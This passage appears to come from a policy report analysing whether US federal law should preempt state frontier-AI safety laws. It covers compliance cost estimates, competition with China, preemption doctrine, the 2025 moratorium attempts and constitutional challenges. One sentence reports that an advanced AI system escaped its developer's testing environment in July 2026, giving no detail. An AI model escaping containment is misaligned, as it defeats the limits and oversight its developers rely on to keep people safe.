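The EU and state rules differ in which developers and risks they cover. The EU applies its heaviest duties to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws, and can extend them to smaller models. As of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen between the two thresholds, according to CSIS. EU rules also cover risks to fundamental rights and large-scale manipulation, which the state laws leave out. An American developer that sells in Europe therefore already has to do much of what the states require.

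CSIS attributes this convergence to the same companies, academics and advocacy groups taking part in each debate. States have also dropped the provisions that companies opposed most, such as the shutdown requirement in SB 1047. That trend may not last. A pending Michigan bill would cover models that cost as little as $5 million in computing, if the developer had spent $100 million on such models within a year. It would also let developers decide whether and how to report incidents. If several states passed laws like that, Cruz's prediction would seem more plausible.

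Some opponents of state laws worry instead that one state will set the rules for everyone. GovTech reported that a document from Cruz's committee objected to letting any one state make AI policy for the whole nation. Thierer told a House committee that companies would have to follow the most aggressive large state wherever they operated (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*). Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* also predicts that companies will keep the same safety practices in every state.

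If companies follow California's law everywhere, they already face something close to a national standard, which weakens the complaint about fifty sets of rules. It is still reasonable to object that California's legislators chose that standard and voters in Texas had no say.

### What compliance costs

Most published estimates of compliance costs come from groups that oppose the rules. Common Sense Institute (2025), which researches Colorado's economy, examined the state's 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems. Crenshaw and Richards (2025) extended its findings to the whole country for the US Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, modeled the effect of strict AI rules on that state. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), written for the American Enterprise Institute, reviewed two government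 estimates.

| Estimate | Rules covered | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Institute | Colorado's 2024 AI law | Economic model that assumes costs rise 1% in six industries | About 40,000 jobs and over $4 billion of state GDP lost in 2030 |
| Crenshaw and Richards | Colorado's requirements applied nationwide | The same model, with a 1% fall in productivity | Up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion of GDP lost by 2030 |
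| James Madison Institute | Strict AI rules affecting Florida | Economic model that assumes businesses become 1% less efficient and workers less productive | $38 billion of output and 54,000 jobs lost each year |
| California's official estimate, in Rinehart | State privacy rules on risk assessments | Hours suggested by people in industry, multiplied by wages | 120 hours, or $6,768, per business in the first year |
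| Commerce Department's estimate, in Rinehart | A proposed federal reporting rule for developers of advanced models | The agency's own estimate of hours | 5,000 hours a year in total, or 333 for each of 15 companies |

None of these estimates covers the California, New York or Illinois frontier laws. The three largest also depend on an assumed loss. Crenshaw and Richards write that the Common Sense Institute "projects" a 1 percent fall in productivity in Colorado, but the institute assumed a 1 percent rise in production costs to show what even a small burden might do. Colorado's legislators have since cut the law back significantly, as Brennen notes, so the Chamber's national figure is based on an earlier version of the law.

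The institute's separate estimate for AI developers depends heavily on its assumptions. It started from research that found the average European venture capital deal raised about 40 percent less money after the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, took effect. Applying the same drop to venture investment in Colorado, the institute calculated that the state would have 764 fewer jobs in 2030. It then applied the 40 percent to the whole technology sector's contribution to growth, and the estimated loss rose to 30,359 jobs. The European study gives no obvious reason to expect such a broad effect.

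The estimates based on working hours are smaller but easier to check. The Commerce Department's estimate is the most relevant, because its rule would have required a few frontier developers to report every quarter. The Chamber and the technology trade group CCIA told the department that its figure was much too low. Rinehart asked three AI chatbots to estimate the work, and their first-year estimates ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. These can't replace company records, but even the highest is less than one employee's working year.

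One technology executive put the cost of the same federal rule at up to $815,500 a year. Suppose that each of the three state laws costs that much and that a developer saves nothing by reusing its documents. The total would be:

3 × $815,500 = $2,446,500 a year.

That is about 0.5 percent of $500 million, the revenue threshold for the heavier state duties, and a smaller share of the biggest developers' revenue. The figure excludes the Illinois audit, any penalties and the cost of delaying a product. An audit or a delay could cost far more than the paperwork.

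KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) confirms that only California's law is in force, so there is little data yet on actual spending. The App Association, which opposes a patchwork of state laws, has acknowledged that "the full economic impact remains uncertain," according to S&P Global Market Intelligence.

The argument that differing state rules raise costs is strongest for small companies, but it applies mostly to AI laws that don't target frontier models. Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told senators that varying state laws give more power to large companies that can afford to comply. Engine warns that a start-up with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations. This could happen to a start-up that uses AI to screen job applicants. But few start-ups train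 frontier models, and those that do avoid the heavier frontier duties if their revenue is under $500 million.

### Do state rules help China?

State rules could help Chinese companies by taking money and staff away from American research, delaying releases or driving investment abroad. The Fortune commentary *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) argues that Chinese companies benefit from a "unified national framework" while American entrepreneurs waste engineering talent on compliance. It concedes that China's approach is not light-touch.

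Since 2023 China has required companies to register many public chatbots and other generative AI services with regulators and undergo security assessments, which cover political content. None of the three state frontier laws requires government approval before release. Chinese companies face rules that are more uniform but in some respects stricter, so the comparison with China does not show that American state laws are more burdensome.

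Frontier developers spend most of their money on computing hardware and researchers. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that AI chips account for roughly half to two-thirds of development costs, and research staff for another quarter to half. It estimates that an individual training program costs hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026, and that single training runs will pass $1 billion by 2027. Even the high compliance estimate above would add little to these costs.

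The two countries also face different limits. US export controls have restricted China's access to the most advanced chips since 2022, while American companies can buy the chips but often struggle to get enough electricity for new data centers. Better algorithms can partly make up for a shortage of chips. CSIS notes that the R1 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek purportedly cost only $6 million, though the computing that led to it seems to have cost much more in total.

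State laws may affect electricity more than they affect model development. Brennen counted 28 state laws on data centers in the first half of 2026, some of which protect other customers from higher power bills or give states more control over construction. Dozens of cities have paused data center projects. President Trump's December 2025 executive order directed federal officials to challenge state AI laws. Yet it listed state rules on data center infrastructure among those that the federal government should not preempt, which is an odd exception if the aim is to keep ahead of China.

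The federal government has also restricted American models more directly than any state has. According to CSIS, it issued an export control directive on June 12, 2026 that blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Officials may have had good security reasons for the directive. The state frontier laws do not limit who can use leading American models.

The computing threshold in the state laws could still favor some Chinese companies, because an efficient developer below it would avoid the duties imposed on its larger American rivals. This is probably the most plausible way for state frontier laws to help China, but the FRONTIER Act uses the same threshold, so moving the rule to the federal level would not by itself solve the problem.

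The effect of state law on American progress would be hard to measure even with more time. Nearly all the leading American developers do business in California, so researchers have no similar group of unregulated companies to compare them with. Chip supply, investment and federal policy also changed while SB 53 was taking effect. The GDPR research offers better evidence that regulation can reduce investment. But the GDPR covers companies across the economy and applies throughout the EU, so its effects show the cost of strict rules rather than differing ones.

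### Would one national rule cost less?

A single federal rule would cost companies less than several state rules with the same requirements, because companies would have one deadline, one set of forms and one regulator. But the three state frontier laws already overlap so much that the savings would be modest, and a federal rule with stricter audits or testing could cost more than complying with all three.

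Cruz seems to care about strictness at least as much as uniformity. After a 2025 hearing with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and three other witnesses, he said all four had agreed that heavy European-style regulation would be "disastrous," whether states or the federal government imposed it (Fox Business, *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*). He also called AI-specific state rules "needlessly duplicative" because criminal, consumer protection and other laws already apply to AI (Senate Commerce Committee, *Will AI's Future be American?*). That is an argument for fewer rules, so one strict national law would not resolve his objection.

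Defenders of state laws reply that no national rule exists, while three states have already acted. State legislators can also act on harms that their residents already face. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, warned in 2025 that Cruz's proposed moratorium would stop the state from enforcing protections against AI-generated child pornography, GovTech reported.

States also try out provisions that Congress can later copy or avoid. According to CSIS, legislators added outside evaluations to the California and New York bills but removed them under industry pressure, and Illinois later enacted an audit requirement. Virginia and Connecticut enacted versions of the independent verification model that later appeared in the draft Great American AI Act. CSIS concludes that Congress should learn from state experiments instead of treating them as an obstacle.

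Thierer answers that states are not laboratories if one or two of them effectively bind the whole country. Colorado's experience gives some support to both sides. Its legislators delayed their law on AI discrimination and then narrowed it, so other states could learn from the attempt with little disruption of their own. But Colorado businesses had to prepare for requirements that kept changing. A mistaken federal law would affect far more companies and might take longer to correct.

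### Safety failures and chip sales

Some members of Congress think weak safeguards threaten the American lead more than regulation does. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, supported the FRONTIER Act after an advanced AI system escaped its developer's testing environment in July 2026. In the sponsors' announcement, she said the country needed both innovation and guardrails "to stay ahead of our adversaries." Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and described the bill as only a first step.

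They argue that a serious accident could damage trust in American AI, cause harm at home or expose valuable technology to rivals. Safety rules could therefore support competitiveness even if they slowed some releases. This is plausible but as hard to measure as Cruz's claim, because nobody knows how many accidents the rules would prevent. Although both members are concerned about safety, they want a federal standard and are not defending state authority.

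Other members worry more about selling advanced chips to China. In 2025 Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, backed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies offer their most advanced products to American buyers before exporting them to China. The Senate included the measure in its version of the annual defense bill, but negotiators left it out of the final one.

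Chip sales affect Chinese AI development more directly than state reporting rules do, because chips are one of China's main constraints and one of the largest costs for any frontier developer. Supporters of exports argue that sales fund American research and keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. They could be right about the long term, but each chip sold to a Chinese developer immediately adds to that developer's computing power.

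### Who supports each side

Business groups, including the Chamber of Commerce and CCIA, generally want Congress to limit state AI laws. CCIA (2026) warned in December that differing definitions and enforcement standards raise compliance costs, but did not estimate by how much. Americans for Prosperity, a free-market advocacy group, supported Cruz's moratorium and said that a patchwork of state laws would "crush startups," according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group aligned with technology companies, also supported the moratorium because of competition with China.

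In support of state AI laws, the Alliance for Secure AI planned advertisements on Fox News streaming and Newsmax to reach conservatives before the 2025 Senate vote (The Texas Tribune, *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI*, 2025). The Institute for Family Studies has also defended state authority. Support for state laws therefore comes partly from conservatives who dislike federal control or worry about AI's effects on children.

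Not all frontier developers oppose state regulation. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. MultiState reports that OpenAI describes the emerging state template as the basis for a national standard and calls the approach "reverse federalism." Matching state laws can benefit a large company by giving it predictable rules that it already largely follows.

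A federal bill may not have the whole industry's support. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act drew opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

Both sides have put large sums into politics. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts independently of candidates, and its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It favors a national framework over separate state rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

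Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards and opposes overriding state laws unless Congress adopts strong protections. These early contributions and commitments are not totals for the 2026 election, but they show that AI companies and their investors were funding both sides of the argument.

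## When federal law overrides state law

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law is "the supreme Law of the Land" and overrides, or preempts, state laws that conflict with it. How much of the California, New York and Illinois frontier AI laws would survive a federal statute depends on how Congress words the statute and how judges read it. *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, divides preemption into express preemption and two implied forms, field and conflict preemption.

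### Express, field and conflict preemption

In express preemption, Congress writes the override into the statute. For example, an act could bar states from enforcing laws that regulate how companies train AI models. Courts would then have to decide which state laws fit that description.

In field preemption, courts conclude that Congress meant to leave states no room to regulate a subject, even though the statute does not say so. If Congress required a federal license for every frontier model and gave one agency exclusive control over licensing, a state licensing requirement would probably be invalid even if its conditions were identical. The Supreme Court has found field preemption in nuclear safety and the registration of foreign nationals.

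Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both federal and state law. If federal law prohibited AI developers from publishing the results of tests for biological weapons risks and a state required them to publish those results, the state rule would be void. The Supreme Court has rejected the argument that a company can avoid such a conflict by no longer selling its product in the state.

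Federal law also overrides a state law that gets in the way of a federal goal. For example, Congress might let developers choose among several security methods to find out which works best. A state law requiring one method would defeat that purpose, even though developers could comply with both laws.

### If Congress does not mention state laws

Most state rules on frontier AI would probably survive a federal statute that did not mention them. Courts look for what Congress intended, and they have often presumed that Congress does not mean to displace the states' traditional power to protect health and safety unless it makes that clear. A long, detailed federal law does not by itself show that Congress meant to bar all state regulation of the subject. Developers would therefore have to follow both sets of rules, except where a state provision conflicted with federal law.

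Companies could still challenge the state laws. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has inconsistently applied the presumption that federal law does not override state law. A developer could also argue that frontier AI is a matter of national security, where the federal interest is dominant. That argument would be stronger against a state rule on sharing weapons-related information with foreign governments than against a requirement to publish a safety framework.

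An explicit preemption clause would settle more of these questions, but not all of them, because courts can find an implied conflict even when the clause does not cover the state law in question.

### Floors, ceilings and moratoriums

A federal floor is a minimum standard that states may exceed. A federal ceiling is a standard that states may not exceed or add to. A moratorium is a ban on making or enforcing state AI laws for a set period, with or without a federal rule in their place.

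Suppose that, from January 2028, federal law requires a developer to have one audit a year and a state requires one every quarter. One of the quarterly audits can also satisfy the federal requirement. Any moratorium lasts three years, after which the state may enforce its rule again.

| Arrangement | The state's quarterly rule | Audits from 2028 to 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | Stays in force | 5 × 4 = 20 |
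| Ceiling | Unenforceable | 5 × 1 = 5 |
| Moratorium with the federal audit rule | Unenforceable until 2031 | (3 × 1) + (2 × 4) = 11 |
| Moratorium without any federal audit rule | Unenforceable until 2031 | (3 × 0) + (2 × 4) = 8 |

States can still regulate under a federal ceiling. Many federal statutes bar state requirements that are "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones, but the Supreme Court has read two such statutes as allowing identical state requirements. Under that wording, a state could keep a yearly audit rule identical to the federal one and let people sue for damages if a developer broke it.

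### How the wording sets the reach

The phrase that connects a preemption clause to its subject largely determines how many state laws the clause blocks. "Relating to" is among the broadest, because it covers any state law with a "connection with" or "reference to" the subject. Congress used it in the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, and the Supreme Court later held that states could not enforce guidelines on airline fare advertising, even though the guidelines did not set fares. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote of a similar clause on employee benefits that a literal reading would not work because "everything is related to everything else." The Court therefore excludes state laws with only a remote effect on the subject.

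The draft Great American AI Act uses the phrase "specifically regulating." Bullock points out that no existing preemption statute contains this phrase, so courts would have no direct precedent. He considers it narrower than "relating to" but broader than "expressly regulates," which appears in the CAN-SPAM Act, the federal junk email law. That law preempts a state law only if the state law names the subject in its text.

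The table predicts what each phrase would do in a clause about the development of AI models.

| State law | "Relating to" | "Specifically regulating" | "Expressly regulates" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers must test frontier models for dangerous capabilities before release | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Chatbot operators must prevent sexual conversations with children, which may require retraining the model | Probably blocked | Disputed | Probably survives |
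| No business may deceive its customers | Possibly blocked when applied to claims about how a model was trained | Probably survives | Survives |

### Judging a state law by its text or its effect

The chatbot law is the hard case because its text regulates operators, but it may change how developers train models. A court that looked only at the text would probably uphold the law, but one that considered this effect might not.

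The Supreme Court looked at the effect of a state law in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). In 2008 an undercover video showed workers at a California slaughterhouse dragging and kicking sick cows. The state responded by strengthening its law on animals that cannot walk. The new version barred slaughterhouses from buying or butchering these animals or selling their meat, and required slaughterhouses to euthanize them immediately. Federal rules let slaughterhouses hold pigs that cannot walk for inspection and sometimes process them for food. The federal meat law also barred states from adding requirements for a slaughterhouse's "premises, facilities and operations."

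Defenders of the California law argued that its ban on sales applied only after the slaughterhouse had finished its operations. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this, holding that the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses" about how to run their operations. Otherwise, any state could have avoided the federal clause by banning the sale of meat produced in a way it disliked.

By the same reasoning, a state probably could not avoid a federal clause on AI development by banning the sale of models trained without a particular safeguard. Bullock expects courts to read "specifically regulating" this way and block state laws that companies can realistically obey only by changing how they develop models.

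He is probably right about obvious workarounds, but his argument is less certain for the chatbot law. California's sales ban helped enforce the same law's other rules on how slaughterhouses handled live animals, but a chatbot operator may be able to comply by using filters or age checks, without retraining the model. The Court also distinguished state bans on slaughtering horses for food, which keep horses out of slaughterhouses, though it did not decide whether those bans were valid. A state that banned companion chatbots for children outright might therefore have a better case than one that told developers how to train the chatbots.

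### Savings clauses

A savings clause lists the state laws that a preemption clause does not override. Congress can override some state laws and allow others within one statute. The Clean Air Act, for example, lets states set stricter limits than the federal ones on pollution from factories and power plants, but generally bars them from setting their own emission standards for new cars. California can ask the federal government for a waiver of that bar.

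Federal AI proposals often exempt "generally applicable" state laws from preemption. Experts agree on very little about what that phrase covers, according to *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* from LawAI, the legal research group where Bullock works. Consumer protection laws are among the clearer examples. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that on October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under their laws against unfair and deceptive business practices, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while speeding up its safety testing. Such an exemption would probably protect suits like these, although OpenAI could argue that a particular claim was an attempt to regulate model development.

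A savings clause does not always protect a state-law claim. The one in the federal car safety law preserves liability under common law, which judges develop through individual cases. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), an injured driver argued that her car should have had an airbag. The Supreme Court agreed that the savings clause kept her claim outside the express preemption clause, but still ruled against her because the claim conflicted with a federal policy of letting manufacturers choose among safety devices. Someone harmed by an AI system could lose for the same reason if Congress had deliberately given developers a choice of safeguards.

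The Supreme Court normally reads a federal ban on state "requirements" as including common law duties, such as the duty to take reasonable care. But it read "a law or regulation" in the federal boat safety act as covering only statutes and formal rules. Congress's choice of words in a frontier AI bill could therefore decide whether victims can sue for negligence.

### Sunsets and state enforcement

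A sunset is a date on which a provision expires unless Congress renews it. Once the three-year preemption in the draft Great American AI Act expired, the state laws it had suspended would become enforceable again, unless the states had repealed them or another federal rule blocked them.

The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 also began with a three-year limit. It stopped states and cities from imposing certain taxes on internet access and online commerce. Congress extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016, so a sunset does not guarantee that states will get their authority back, though supporters of preemption have to win another vote to keep it in place.

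Congress can also let states enforce a federal rule even when they cannot write their own. Under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, state attorneys general can sue companies in federal court on behalf of their residents. They normally have to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) first, and they cannot sue a company over the same violations while the FTC has its own case against it. In 2019 the FTC and New York's attorney general together obtained $170 million from Google and YouTube for collecting children's data without parental consent.

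A similar provision in a frontier law would keep one national standard while reducing the risk that a federal agency neglected to enforce it. The drawback for companies is that dozens of state attorneys general might interpret the same duty differently.

### What *Murphy v. NCAA* does not allow

Congress can invite state officials to enforce federal law but cannot order them to. The Supreme Court established this in 1997, when it struck down a requirement that local police run background checks on gun buyers. The same principle, called anticommandeering, stops Congress from telling state legislatures which laws to pass.

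In *Murphy v. Nat'l Collegiate Athletic Ass'n* (2018), the Court applied the principle to a federal law that prohibited states from authorizing sports gambling. New Jersey had repealed some of its own gambling bans, and the sports leagues argued that the repeal broke the federal law. The Court sided with New Jersey. The provision it struck down only ordered states to keep their bans, without making it illegal for anyone to run a gambling business.

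The Supreme Court set two conditions for valid preemption. Congress must be using a power that the Constitution gives it, such as the power to regulate interstate commerce. The federal provision must also be best read as regulating private actors, either by restricting them or by giving them rights.

The second question depends on what the clause does, not only on how it is worded. The Airline Deregulation Act is worded like an order to states, providing that no state may enact or enforce certain laws, but the Court accepted it because it gives airlines a right to operate free of those laws. A frontier statute that put federal duties on developers and freed them from competing state duties should meet this condition fairly easily.

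### Would a bare ban on state AI laws be valid?

The dispute is about a law that blocks state AI rules without putting a federal rule in their place, as the House proposed in 2025. In *House Moratorium on State AI Laws is Over-Broad, Unproductive, and Likely Unconstitutional*, Goodman (2025) argues that the proposal was not preemption, because Congress had not regulated AI. In her view, Congress would only be telling states not to legislate, which *Murphy* forbids. She adds that some scholars think even the much narrower ban on internet taxes would fail that test today. Hung (2026) also examines the proposal under the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states or the people the powers that the Constitution does not give the federal government. Hung favors a system in which federal and state governments cooperate.

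Riggs, in *Moratoria After Murphy*, thinks a bare ban would be bad policy but constitutional. He argues that the Supreme Court has never struck down an express preemption clause because Congress had not itself regulated the subject, and that Congress can create a right without a regulatory program. The Civil Rights Act of 1866, for example, gave citizens of every race the same right to make contracts without setting up a system for making them. In his view, an AI moratorium would give people and companies a right not to be subject to certain state laws.

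A moratorium that blocked only new laws would complicate this. Riggs imagines that California bans students from using AI to write essays before the moratorium begins, and Montana tries to do the same afterward. Only the Montana students could use AI for their essays, so the federal law does not seem to give everyone the same right. He answers that each student would have the same right not to be subject to AI laws passed after the cutoff date. Airlines have a comparable right, since they are free from state laws about fares but must still obey state laws against racial discrimination.

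Riggs has the better reading of *Murphy* where state laws restrict private companies. The gambling law forced states to keep restrictions on private businesses, whereas a moratorium would remove such restrictions, and removing a restriction is much easier to describe as a private right. Still, judges could give weight to the fact that the airline law left federal regulation of airlines in place and that the Court described the airlines' freedom as subject to federal constraints.

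His theory works less well for laws about a state's own use of AI. Goodman mentions a Texas bill that would have required state agencies to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system. Blocking such a law would mainly tell Texas how to run its agencies, without freeing any private company from an obligation, so it looks much more like commandeering. Goodman also doubts that Congress's power over interstate commerce extends to every local use, such as a Tennessee company's product for Tennessee schools. That doubt is a weak objection to a bill on frontier models, which developers sell nationwide, but a stronger one to a ban on nearly all state AI laws.

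### Do state AI laws already burden interstate commerce too much?

Some opponents of state AI laws argue that courts can strike down these laws without a new federal statute. They rely on the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that courts infer from Congress's power over interstate commerce. It prevents states from favoring their own businesses over out-of-state ones and, in some cases, from placing excessive burdens on trade between states.

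Andreessen Horowitz made this argument in September 2025. According to a Justice Department memo, the attorney general created an AI Litigation Task Force in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws on this and other grounds. LawAI considers the argument meritless when applied to the laws that President Trump's December 2025 executive order singled out. The law firm Ropes & Gray also expects the administration's theories to face significant obstacles in court (*Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push*, 2026).

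The main obstacle is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in spaces too small for them to turn around, including pigs raised in other states. Producers argued that California was in effect regulating farms elsewhere. All nine justices rejected the idea that this effect alone made the law almost automatically invalid, since many ordinary state laws affect behavior in other states.

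The producers also asked the Court to weigh the law's burdens against its benefits. Under a 1970 precedent, *Pike v. Bruce Church*, a state law that treats everyone equally is still invalid if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) reports that five justices thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden, and six thought courts could still weigh burdens against benefits. Only four justices held both views, so the producers lost.

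The state frontier laws look fairly safe after this decision. They apply equally to in-state and out-of-state developers, and they mostly require paperwork, which appears to cost large developers little.

A state rule on how to train a model would be more vulnerable because a frontier developer would be unlikely to train a separate model for each state, whereas pork producers could keep a separate supply for California. *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* argues that the validity of state internet laws should depend partly on whether a service can tell which state its users are in. A developer can use location to show New Yorkers a different notice or block them, but a training rule would change the model for everyone unless the company left the state. Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that courts might consider "sweeping extraterritorial effects" when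 weighing burdens. The Court left open what happens when two states impose contradictory requirements.

The federal government has not always used this argument. On April 24, 2026, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on AI discrimination. Its complaint did not mention effects on interstate commerce, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) quotes officials objecting instead that the law forced companies to build diversity policies into their products. In August, the department also backed xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of people, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

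Congress can settle the commerce question by preempting state AI laws or by clearly authorizing them. Clear authorization would protect those laws even if they would otherwise burden interstate commerce too much. A federal law that set minimum standards and explicitly approved stricter state rules could therefore make those rules easier to defend in court than they are now.

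## Blocking state AI laws without a federal rule in their place

Republican leaders in Congress tried and failed twice in 2025 to block enforcement of state AI laws without first passing a federal law to replace them. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order with the same goal. A year later, the order had led to lawsuits and a long wait for broadband grants, but the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois remained law.

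### The ten-year ban in the 2025 budget bill

The House Energy and Commerce Committee released the first version of the moratorium on May 11, 2025, as part of the budget reconciliation bill that Republicans called the One Big Beautiful Bill. It would have barred state and local governments from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years after the bill became law, according to the text quoted in a Tech Policy Press tracker. The committee approved it along party lines, according to *Buried in Congress's Budget Bill is a Push to Halt AI Oversight* (Branch and Beller, 2025).

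"Automated decision system" was the broadest of the three terms. It included any process based on statistical modeling or data analytics that produced a score, classification or recommendation to replace or materially influence a human decision. A statistical formula for ranking job applicants could have met that definition even if nobody considered it AI.

The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate* explains that the final text covered state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI that had "entered into interstate commerce." It had four main exceptions:

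- laws that mainly removed legal obstacles to AI or sped up permits and procurement for it;
- general laws that treated AI the same way as other systems doing comparable work;
- reasonable fees, based on cost, that also treated AI like comparable systems;
- provisions that carried a criminal penalty.

None of these would have kept the three frontier laws enforceable, since those laws apply specifically to AI and rely on civil penalties. States could still have passed such laws, because the text only barred enforcement. But if the ban had taken effect when Trump signed the budget bill on July 4, 2025, California could not have enforced SB 53 until July 2035, nine and a half years after the law came into force.

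Under the criminal exception, which the House added late, a state could have kept an AI rule if it made violations a crime, but not if it punished them with a milder civil fine.

The House vote is poor evidence of support for the moratorium, because it was one provision in a huge tax and spending bill. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, said afterward that she had not known the AI provision was in it and would have voted no if she had.

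### Broadband money and the Byrd rule

The Senate's Byrd rule keeps ordinary legislation out of reconciliation bills. Any senator can object to a provision that does not change federal spending or revenue, or whose budgetary effect is "merely incidental" to its policy. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on whether the objection is valid. The Senate needs 60 votes to keep a provision that breaks the rule.

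Nextgov's *House budget bill would put 10-year pause on state AI regulation* (2025) warned in May that the ban might not survive this test. The same section of the bill gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize federal computer systems (*Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws*), but that spending did not make the ban itself a budget matter.

Ted Cruz, whose Commerce Committee handled the provision in the Senate, rewrote it in June as a condition on broadband grants. The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program is a $42.45 billion federal fund that helps states extend high-speed internet. Cruz proposed adding $500 million to it, and states that took the new money would have to stop enforcing their AI laws for ten years. This tied the moratorium directly to federal spending and weakened the objection based on *Murphy v. NCAA*, since a state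 could refuse the money and keep enforcing its laws.

The pressure on states depended on which money they could lose. Divided equally, $500 million comes to $10 million a state, which California could easily have turned down. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the wording also endangered the original $42.45 billion, including about $1.86 billion for California. The parliamentarian first accepted the provision, then asked Cruz to make clear that the condition applied only to the new money. That limit made the provision safer under the Byrd rule but gave states much less reason to comply.

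### The Cruz-Blackburn deal and the 99 to 1 vote

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was one of the moratorium's main opponents in her party. Her state had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On June 29, 2025, she and Cruz agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt more state laws.

| Version | Length | Effect on states | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
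| House committee, May 11 | 10 years | Could not enforce AI laws | Laws that help AI; general laws that treat AI like other systems |
| House, May 22 | 10 years | The same | The same, plus criminal provisions |
| Senate broadband version, June | 10 years | Had to choose between new broadband money and enforcing AI laws | Similar to the House's |
| Cruz and Blackburn, June 29 | 5 years | The same choice | Added child safety, deceptive practices, and a person's name, voice and likeness |

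The new exemptions would not have protected a state law that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and companies could have challenged almost any child safety or voice-cloning law in court on that ground. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day after it became public. She said Congress should not block state protections until it had passed federal laws such as the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy law.

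She then joined Cantwell to offer an amendment removing the provision. The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 in the early hours of July 1, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting against. Trump signed the bill without the moratorium three days later, as McDermott's *No state AI law moratorium in One Big Beautiful Bill Act* recounts.

The Senate was less opposed to preemption than the vote count suggests. Once the deal had collapsed, the moratorium's supporters had little to gain by defending it, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Blackburn objected mainly to the timing. She wanted federal protections in place before Congress blocked state laws, and she described the federal laws she hoped for as preemptive.

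The vote is a weak guide to how a federal safety standard that overrides state rules would do, because the Senate did not vote on one that night. It is much better evidence about this measure. Senators would not block state laws for years while offering the public nothing in return. More than 260 state legislators had opposed the measure, along with state attorneys general and privacy groups (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

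### The defense bill

In November 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said that Republican leaders were looking for a way to put a ban on enforcing state AI laws into the annual defense authorization bill. Trump supported the idea the next day in a social media post, quoted by Quinlan, in which he demanded "one Federal Standard" and told Congress to put it in the defense bill or pass it separately. Scalise had not published any text, but the ban he had described would stop states from enforcing their laws and, unlike a federal standard, would set no federal duties for AI companies.

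Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called the proposal "a poison pill." His opposition was a serious threat because the defense bill needed Democratic votes to reach 60 in the Senate. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology told Quinlan that the proposal had nothing to do with defense. Scalise conceded in early December that the defense bill was not the right place for it, and negotiators left it out of the final text.

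No moratorium without a federal rule in place of the state laws has come as close to passing since. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main federal attempts to override state AI laws in the year to late November 2026 as an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of them a statute. In Congress, attention moved to bills that combine preemption with federal duties, such as the Great American AI Act, which would preempt state laws for three years.

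### The executive order of December 2025

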